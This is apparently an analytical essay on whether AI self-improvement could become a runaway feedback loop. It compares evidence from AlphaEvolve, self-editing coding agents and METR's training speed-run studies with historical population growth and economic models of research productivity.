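Some components are already close to their maximum performance. One example is a kernel, a small program that performs one heavy operation, such as multiplying matrices, on an AI chip. A kernel that runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency can at most double in speed. If each round removes half of the remaining waste, efficiency rises to 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.75%, and the speed gains shrink from 50% to 17% to 7%.

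The other way concerns systems with several necessary parts. Suppose training a model involves two processes, and the total compute is the sum of what each uses. Efficiency is the inverse of compute used, so overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose also that A₁ and A₂ both start at 1 and AI improves only the second process.

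| Efficiency of part 2 | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from improving part 2 by a further 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01% |
| no limit | 1.00 | none |

Perfecting the second part only doubles the whole. The last column is an elasticity, equal to the second part's share of the total cost. As that part gets cheaper, its share shrinks, and so does the benefit of making it cheaper still. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law in computer engineering. Even if AI can keep improving the second part forever, the loop stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first.

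### AlphaEvolve and the kernel

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name in which the company's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs go into a database that supplies material for the next proposals. One of its tasks was to speed up a kernel used for training Gemini itself. The paper reports that AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for cutting a large matrix multiplication into smaller tiles and left the kernel's mathematics unchanged. It developed the rule on half of the matrix shapes that engineers had used, and the researchers checked it on the other half.

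The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speed-up shortens the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of the total, the kernel originally took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved at most about 5%.

AlphaEvolve contains two loops. Within a single search, each good program helps produce the next. This feedback clearly works, since a variant that always went back to the initial program did worse on both mathematical tasks in the comparison. The wider loop runs through Gemini, because cheaper training allows better Gemini models, which make AlphaEvolve better. A 1% saving in training strengthens that loop very little. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because the search took days, while experts had needed months according to the white paper, or weeks according to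 the announcement.

A year later, most of the improvements listed in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) are in other places, such as memory caches, a database system and the design of the company's next AI chips. This fits the expected pattern, since once one component uses few resources, further gains have to come from others.

### An agent that edits its own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools, instructions and a workflow. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which such an agent rewrites the surrounding program. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the newer system tests each change instead.

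The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The archive keeps weaker agents because a change that looks unpromising may later lead to a much better one.

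After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real problems in Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The new features included better editing tools and ways of handling long inputs. The language model's weights stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

To test whether the improved agents had become better at improving themselves, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. The self-modifying version did better, so m was above zero. We cannot tell from the start and end scores whether m was above one, or whether later rounds gained less than earlier ones. The argument also requires that an agent with a higher test score be better at modifying agents. This is plausible because both are coding tasks, but an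 agent could improve at one without improving at the other. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by what an agent's whole line of descendants achieves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists it alongside Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Shaving seconds off a training run

The NanoGPT speed-run is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight AI chips. The contest logs every successful step. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a human. One of these systems, Station, found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for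 months.

In a second study, METR (2026) let six models work alone on the contest's code, starting from record 78. Each run cost up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 chips for experiments. Each agent could build on its own best version of the code, but the language model behind it stayed the same, because a faster way to train a tiny model does not improve GPT-5.5. The experiment therefore measures how far one generation of agents gets before its gains lead to better language models.

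The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, did not make training faster. Their apparent gains were random variation in timing and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were good enough to accept. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the data loader, but called the changes in general "mostly fiddling with knobs".

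METR compares agents with people by what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. It estimated that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. This gives a horizon of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Above those budgets, people achieve more than the agents for the same money. The human cost is a rough guess, and the horizons are sensitive to it. If a 1% speed-up cost $1,000 in human work, the horizons would fall to $120 and $160. If it cost $10,000, they would rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

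The newer agents' returns shrank without reaching a plateau. Each doubling of spending added roughly the same gain, so equal increases in spending added less each time, in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The total gain has no limit in this pattern, but further gains soon become very expensive. For example, if each doubling added 0.3 percentage points, another 1.5 points would take five doublings and raise a $10,000 budget to $320,000, while people would charge $3,750 for the same gain at METR's estimated rate. Experiments made up most of the agents' costs, and METR thinks a better set-up would be cheaper but would probably not raise the largest speed-up the agents reach.

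### Apples within reach

If an agent beats a human on a budget of $1,000, why not run it twice and get twice the gain? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, answer with a picture of a robot and a human picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and quick but can reach only the lower branches. Let h be the share of apples within its reach, x_H and x_A the spending on the human and the robot (or agent), and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. Then

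apples remaining = h·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−r_H·x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both the robot and the human can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the human can reach. Suppose h is 0.4, the human has not started, and one run of the robot has r_A·x_A = 2. The first run takes 35% of all the apples, the second 5% and the third 0.6%. Each run yields about 0.135 times as much as the one before, so the 1/(1 − m) formula applies and gives a total of exactly 40%. The gains fade here because the robot is using up the apples it can reach.

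Under the model, each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, after which human research continues at its old proportional rate. Cunningham and Shetty's loose estimates of that jump, as of March 2026, range from about a week to a month of professional work. They mention that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try some 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut the time to reach the performance of GPT-2, an early language model, by around 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking research.

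Cunningham and Shetty model the feedback by letting the robot grow taller as people and robots harvest more apples. With human effort held fixed, the robot's progress sustains itself if the height gained per apple, multiplied by the density of apples just above its current reach, is greater than 1. This product corresponds to m. Nobody has measured it, and it can change with height, so progress might stall where apples are sparse and speed up where they are dense. In terms of METR's time horizon, each doubling of the horizon must let agents find enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation.

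### When the loop can change the design

A kernel's maximum speed depends on what it has to compute. The chip limits how many operations it can perform per second, but a different method may need fewer operations. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 needed by the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. That saves only 2% of the multiplications in each matrix product, but tuning the old method could not have achieved it.

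The speed-run is a larger example. Its contributors reached a 31-fold improvement by replacing parts of the original design. If they had only polished the code, they would have run out of improvements long before that. One replacement was Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training). It cut training time by 21%, and companies have since used it for models thousands of times larger. METR also found that the human effort needed for each further 1% improvement stayed roughly flat while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This surprised METR, which doubts the effort would stay flat over a wider range, but it should have risen if the process were nearing a ceiling.

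Self-improving software would therefore have to find new designs as well as improve existing ones. Zhang and colleagues note that their agents could in principle rewrite the code that trains their language model, but the study left this out because training is so expensive. So far there is little evidence that AI can make the deeper changes. METR rated all four AI-credited speed-run records as shallow or moderate, while people came up with the breakthrough, Muon. But METR also found that those four records were much like a random sample of recent human ones, and four cases are too few to tell whether agents are limited or deep ideas are simply rare.

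These limits also shift as models improve. In METR's experiment, agents using GPT-5 made no real improvement, but agents using GPT-5.5 made changes that the maintainer would accept. A person can also redesign part of a system in a way that gives agents new, easy improvements to make, so a plateau in one long run is little evidence of where the next generation of agents will stop. For the loop to continue without people, though, agents would have to make those redesigns themselves, and the effort required could not rise faster than their ability.

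## World population: a feedback loop that stopped accelerating

Population and invention have formed a feedback loop throughout human history. More people make more inventions, and inventions such as the plough make it possible to feed more people. For about three centuries, and on some readings for much longer, the population followed a hyperbola, the p = 2 curve of the first section. In the 1960s, its growth rate peaked and began to fall.

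In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The curve solves a feedback equation with an exponent of 2.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. On this curve, the population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the date of von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for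 November 13, 2026*).

### How the forecast fared

The table compares the formula with the recorded population. The records up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are United Nations (UN) estimates. The growth columns give the average annual rate over the following ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, recorded |
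|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | – | – |

For 1 July 2026, the formula gives more than 470 billion people. The UN-based figure in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) is 8.30 billion, growing at 0.83% a year.

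For a long time the forecast looked accurate, or even too cautious. Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to the historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Scientists predicted Friday Nov. 13, 2026 would be ‘Doomsday’*, the population began to fall behind the forecast only around 1993. But the recorded growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and by the 1980s it was well below the formula's. A population is the sum of all its past growth, so the slowdown did not show in the total until the 1990s.

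The article's predictions were remarkably accurate up to that point, as MacEachern says, but a much simpler forecast was better. Someone in 1960 who just extended the 1950s growth rate of 1.8% a year would have predicted 5.2 billion people for 1990, 6.3 billion for 2000 and 9.0 billion for 2020. These predictions are closer than the hyperbola's in every row of the table after the first.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

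Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot explained their curve only loosely, suggesting that people who can communicate join forces against nature. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993.

His simple model starts with farming on a fixed amount of land. Total output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is the population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore A·N^(α − 1), which falls as the population grows.

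Thomas Malthus argued that when income is above the level at which births balance deaths, the population grows until crowding pushes income back down. If that level is ȳ, the population settles at N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α)). With α at 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income per person.

Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Once somebody has invented the wheel, a thousand people can use the idea as easily as ten. Twice as many people therefore make technology grow twice as fast, at the rate g·N, where g measures how inventive each person is. Since the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology,

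dN/dt = [g/(1 − α)]·N²

which is hyperbolic growth. Neither link would produce it alone. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of how many people there were, the population would grow exponentially. If the population were fixed, technology would grow exponentially.

The exponent of 2 depends on the assumption that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention instead adds a fixed amount, the percentage gains shrink as technology advances. With α at 2/3, the exponent then falls to 5/3, and growth still accelerates. Kremer's estimates of the exponent from population data range from about 1.9 to 2.4, depending on which years he includes and how he weights them.

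### A million years of data, and five pieces of land

Kremer's population series begins a million years ago with 125,000 humans. It reaches 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Annual growth was below 0.001% before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Across the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher. The fitted line gave nearly zero growth at zero population, as the model requires.

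But something other than population size may have sped up technology over the same period, and so raised the population growth rate. Kremer therefore looked for places that had started out alike and were then cut off from each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. In his model, the regions with more land, and so more people, should then have developed technology faster.

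| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

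This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five cases. A larger landmass also has more climates and more species to domesticate, so land could matter even if the number of inventors did not. The model also predicts only about a sixth of the Americas' actual population.

The Malthusian half of the loop has independent support. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but not significantly richer ones.

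### The link that broke

The simple model assumes that the population adjusts to new technology at once, but there is a limit to how fast people have children. Once there were enough inventors, technology improved faster than the population could grow, and income per person began to rise. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) describes the same change in living standards, which barely moved for thousands of years and then rose dramatically.

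At first, higher incomes meant more surviving children, so population growth rose with income. Beyond a certain income, the effect reversed and growth fell. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists, including the spread of education and the income that parents, especially mothers, give up to raise children when wages are high. The result is the demographic transition, which the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes as a historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families.

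The loop ended because of its own acceleration. Faster invention made people richer, and richer people had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more people. Food did not run out, and people did not stop inventing things.

The number of people added each year kept rising for some time after the growth rate peaked. The world added about 67 million people a year in the 1960s and 88 million a year in the 1980s. It added 69 million in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). That is close to the 1960s figure, but the population is now more than twice as large.

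Kremer's extended model reproduces this slowdown, but he published it about twenty-five years after the peak, and he assumed that births fall at high incomes because the evidence already suggested they did. Someone with only the simple version in 1960 would have projected much the same curve as von Foerster did.

Von Foerster and his co-authors did discuss family size. Their article ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families. Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, thinks this criticism takes the forecast too literally. According to Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s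 “doomsday” equation* (2026), the date was tongue-in-cheek, and the larger point was that extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves.

World fertility is now close to the level at which each generation just replaces itself. In August 2026, Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reported on a paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author that puts it at about 2.2 children per woman or lower. The paper forecasts that the population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier, as ThePrint reported. Neither forecast includes a return to accelerating growth.

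### Guesswork about the distant past

For most of the period Kremer covers, nobody counted people. His main source is an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Other scholars' estimates, which Kremer prints in an appendix, range from 133 million to 300 million for the year 1. For 4000 BC, one of them is 86.5 million, while McEvedy and Jones estimate 7 million.

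Kremer replies that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also repeated the analysis with three rival sets of estimates and found a positive relationship each time. This answers the worry about random error fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about errors that several sources share. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that Angus Maddison's historical series draws heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, and that Bradford De Long's estimates of world output use Kremer's population figures. Long-run curves of population and output may therefore agree partly because they contain the same guesses.

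*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, a 2012 paper, finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 followed the square of a hyperbola, an even steeper curve than that of population. The early part of any such curve is no more reliable than the population estimates behind it.

### One hyperbola or several phases

Growth may have gone through a few long, roughly exponential phases, each faster than the last, rather than accelerating continuously. The jumps between phases would have come with farming and industry. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, has long interpreted economic history this way.

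Kremer's own figures give this view some support. Between 4000 BC and 1000 BC the population grew from 7 million to 50 million, or about 0.066% a year. Between the years 1 and 1000 the population was several times larger but grew more slowly, from 170 million to 265 million, or 0.044% a year. Kremer's statistical tests for breaks give mixed results. He finds no break at 1800 with the full data, but finds one if he leaves out the years after 1960.

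Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record with newer data. Growth was close to exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BC, with the population roughly tripling every three thousand years. It then accelerated gently until about 1700, when the speed of growth quadrupled. From 1700 to 2000, the population followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, a 2025 analysis, also finds that a hyperbola best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era, and that growth has followed a different pattern for the last six decades.

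The evidence for hyperbolic growth is good for about three centuries and weak for the millennia before. The growth rate rose enormously between the Stone Age and 1960, but whether it rose smoothly with the number of people or in a few large steps depends mostly on early population estimates that nobody can check. The answer affects when we should expect a feedback loop to accelerate growth. In Kremer's simple model, acceleration follows from the size of the population alone, while in a history of phases it requires another innovation like farming or the steam engine.

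### Extrapolating a good fit

Even where a hyperbola fits well, the date at which it reaches infinity is uncertain. The interactive web page *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a date around 2100 also gives a reasonably good fit if the power in the formula is 1.17 instead of 0.99. This changes the exponent in the feedback equation only from 2.01 to 1.85. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette estimated 2052, plus or minus ten years.

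Von Foerster and his co-authors were reassured by their calculation that Elizabeth I, with the evidence available in her day, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. Yakovenko's fit suggests that early predictions would have been much less accurate. The curve that describes the population up to 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130, and if growth had stayed on it, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. That curve had fitted for more than eleven thousand years, but a little over three centuries later it was too low by a factor of ten.

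Yakovenko forecasts that world population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN's figure for July 2026 is already higher. He fitted World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's, but with population growing 0.8% a year, the World Bank's figure will probably pass his predicted peak soon too.

The acceleration was still real. The growth rate rose more than a thousandfold before it peaked, so a loop of this kind can run for a very long time before one of its links fails. A forecaster could not have told from population counts up to 1960 which link would fail, and would have needed to study how family size changes with income.

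The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the slowdown "cancelled" the singularity because growth in technology had depended on growth in the number of people. He adds that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers. That would replace the broken link in the feedback loop, since a richer society could then buy more research without having more children.

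## Scientific research: ideas that get harder to find

In Kremer's simple model, a thousand people improve technology by the same percentage each year whether their best tool is a plough or a steam engine. If research in general worked like that, a fixed number of scientists could keep technology growing exponentially forever, and a growing number would make growth accelerate. But the number of researchers rose enormously over the twentieth century, and growth in the United States did not speed up.

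In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that allows for this:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the pace.

The exponent λ describes how research progress depends on the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 1/2, they make only 41% more, for example because some of them unknowingly do the same work.

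The exponent β describes how past progress affects the next step. At β = 0, a 1% improvement takes the same effort however advanced the technology already is. This is the case in Kremer's simple model and in an influential growth model that Paul Romer published in 1990. If β is between 0 and 1, each discovery makes the next gain of the same absolute size easier, but the next gain of the same percentage harder. At β = 1, equal absolute gains always take the same effort. Above 1, even those take more effort as the technology advances.

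When L is fixed, this equation again has the form dy/dt = k·y^p, with p = 1 − β. A constant number of researchers therefore produces accelerating growth only if β is negative. Cunningham and colleagues, who start their models of AI progress from the same equation, note that 1 − β is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### Why steady growth takes more and more researchers

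Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, g = δ·L^λ·A^(−β). New researchers push it up and past progress pushes it down. If L grows at the rate n, then L^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at βg. The two effects cancel when

g = λn/β

With λ = 1, n = 4% and β = 3.1, which are close to estimates for the US economy, technology grows by 1.3% a year. The same algebra gives the logistic equation dg/dt = g·(λn − βg), so the growth rate g returns to λn/β after any disturbance.

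The formula includes the rate at which the number of researchers grows, but not the number itself or δ. If a government doubles the share of people who do research, technology's growth rate in the example doubles at once and then gradually returns to 1.3%. Technology ends up 25% more advanced than it would otherwise have been, because 2^(λ/β) is 1.25. The ratio λ/β, here 0.32, is the return to research, meaning the lasting percentage gain in technology from a 1% increase in research.

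Growth can return to its long-run rate very slowly. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) considers an economy that grows at 2% a year but has a long-run rate of 1%. If β is 3, half of the excess disappears in 14 years. If β is 0.2, this takes 203 years, so a temporary boost would be hard to distinguish from a permanent one.

Jones thinks that US growth has been above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. Income per person has risen 2% a year since the 1950s, and by his rough accounting, population growth contributed only 0.3 percentage points of that. A larger share of people in research contributed 0.7 points, more schooling 0.5, less waste of talent and other resources 0.3, and a larger share of people in work 0.2. None of these last four sources can keep adding to growth forever.

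Better researchers are not an easy substitute for more researchers. In Jones's example, each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, but people can't keep adding years of education. For quality to grow exponentially, someone whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that. (Machines that replace researchers might not have this limit.)

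### Freezing the research force

Now suppose the number of researchers stops growing. If A starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is g₀, then

A = (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

After a while, A grows roughly as t^(1/β). It grows without limit, but each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β. Every process in the table starts out growing at 10% a year.

| β | Growth rate divided by, per doubling | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
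|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 8.6 | 24 years | 209 years | 1,796 years |
| 1 | 2 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 7.4 years | 8.5 years | 9.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |

At β = 0.2, progress slows so gradually that it would look exponential over a short period, while at β = 3.1 it almost stops after the first doubling.

The economy in the earlier example, which was growing at 1.3% a year, would slow to half that rate 25 years after the freeze. Its technology would take 189 years to double instead of 54, and another 1,600 years or so to double again. If an economy was on its steady path before the freeze, its growth rate halves after 1/(λn) years, whatever the value of β, so the faster its research force had been growing, the sooner its growth rate halves.

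### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests the assumption that β is zero. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. If β were zero and λ were 1, this ratio would stay constant.

To count researchers, they divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of college-educated men. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. This method gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less.

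"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research effort across the whole US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Almost all of the fall comes from effort rising without raising growth, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

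The table shows estimates from the working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), which assumes that λ is 1. The crops have two values because the estimate depends on which kinds of research are counted.

| Technology | Period | Research productivity, change per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
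| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is far smaller for chips because they improved so much. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and each doubling raised the effort needed to keep up that pace by only about 15%. Over more than twenty doublings, this added up to an 18-fold increase in effort. In the whole economy, one doubling of technology raises the effort needed for the same growth rate about tenfold.

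The pattern has exceptions. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms, but it rose in some of them, and for cotton on one of the two measures. In some areas of cancer research, it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas may get easier to find for a while in a young field. In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the analysis of US firms with firms in China and Germany and found that research productivity had fallen there too.

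### What the measure leaves open

One dispute is over whether to measure progress in percentages or in absolute gains. An OECD essay cites US corn between 1980 and 2008, when research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields went from about 100 bushels to 150, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would count this as ideas getting harder to find, while their critics would say that the same research effort was producing the same gain each year. Both descriptions correspond to β = 1 in Jones's equation. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That question is more useful for studying a feedback loop, because accelerating growth means a rising percentage growth rate.

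The amount of research is also uncertain. For chips, the 18-fold increase becomes 8-fold if the count includes only the semiconductor share of each firm's R&D, estimated from its patents, and 26-fold on a broader count. Statistics that missed more R&D in the early years than later would exaggerate the increase. The choice of wage series matters less. In the 2019 *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom and colleagues tried two others, which lowered β for the US economy to about 2.5 and left it at 0.2 for chips.

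Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. If research effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.3%, then λ = 1 with β = 3.1 fits the data, but so does λ = 1/2 with β = 1.55. If research effort were frozen, each doubling of technology would divide the growth rate by 8.6 in the first case but by only 2.9 in the second. Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly because wages already adjust for talent and partly because economists do not agree on any other value.

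The main recent criticism is that productivity growth is not the same as ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to confidential census records on US firms from 1977 onwards. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose over the following four decades. An extra 1% of R&D spending went with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain declined.

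How far this contradicts a high β depends on how much each patent adds to technology. If each adds a fixed amount, more patents per unit of research mean only that β is below 1, so the growth rate would still fall after a freeze. If each adds a fixed percentage, β would have to be negative, and something else must have held growth back for forty years. Fort and colleagues mention regulation and market structure as possible causes, and suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. They also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Their results make it risky to treat 3.4 as a fact about how hard discovery is, but they don't show that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing exponentially.

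Fort and colleagues also argue that researchers can always make Jones's equation fit by choosing a new β for each industry and period. This is a fair objection to using an old β to predict what happens in a new field such as AI.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a similar equation for machine intelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

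Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman works through the model by letting the machine gradually take over the design work.

Intelligence I grows linearly while a human team of fixed size does the work and recalcitrance R is constant. Once the machine is so capable that the team hardly matters, optimization power is roughly proportional to I. If R is still constant, dI/dt = I/R, so growth becomes exponential even though the problem has not become any easier.

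Constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1 in Jones's equation, because equal absolute gains always require the same effort. When λ = 1, other cases translate as follows.

| β | Recalcitrance | Fixed human team | Machine supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls as 1/I | exponential | infinite at a finite date |
| 1 | constant | linear | exponential |
| 2 | rises in proportion to I | grows as √t | linear |

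The machine's own effort raises the exponent by exactly one, the "one more power" that Hanson asked Yudkowsky about in 2008.

Bostrom also considered the case in the first row. He argued that if a roughly constant human effort had been doubling a system's capability every 18 months, recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. If the machine then begins to contribute, at first doing as much work as its human team, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by about month 18 and becomes infinite almost immediately afterwards.

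Bostrom based the 18-month figure on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, combined with progress in software. But the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Hoffman notes that Bostrom says this in a footnote, and adds that in many industries costs fall as firms produce more, so exponential progress may simply reflect exponentially growing production.

### Thorstad's fishing pond

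In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses diminishing returns as one of his main arguments against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are shrewder and live deeper. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

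Human research slows down partly because researchers have to keep up with a growing body of knowledge, and Thorstad concedes that machines may be better at this. But he argues that research also gets harder as the easier ideas are used up, and that replacing the researchers does not change this. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement becomes large when compounded over many rounds.

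This is a strong reply to people who infer an intelligence explosion from early successes. Chalmers, for example, supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from a time when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that returns stay high while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude.

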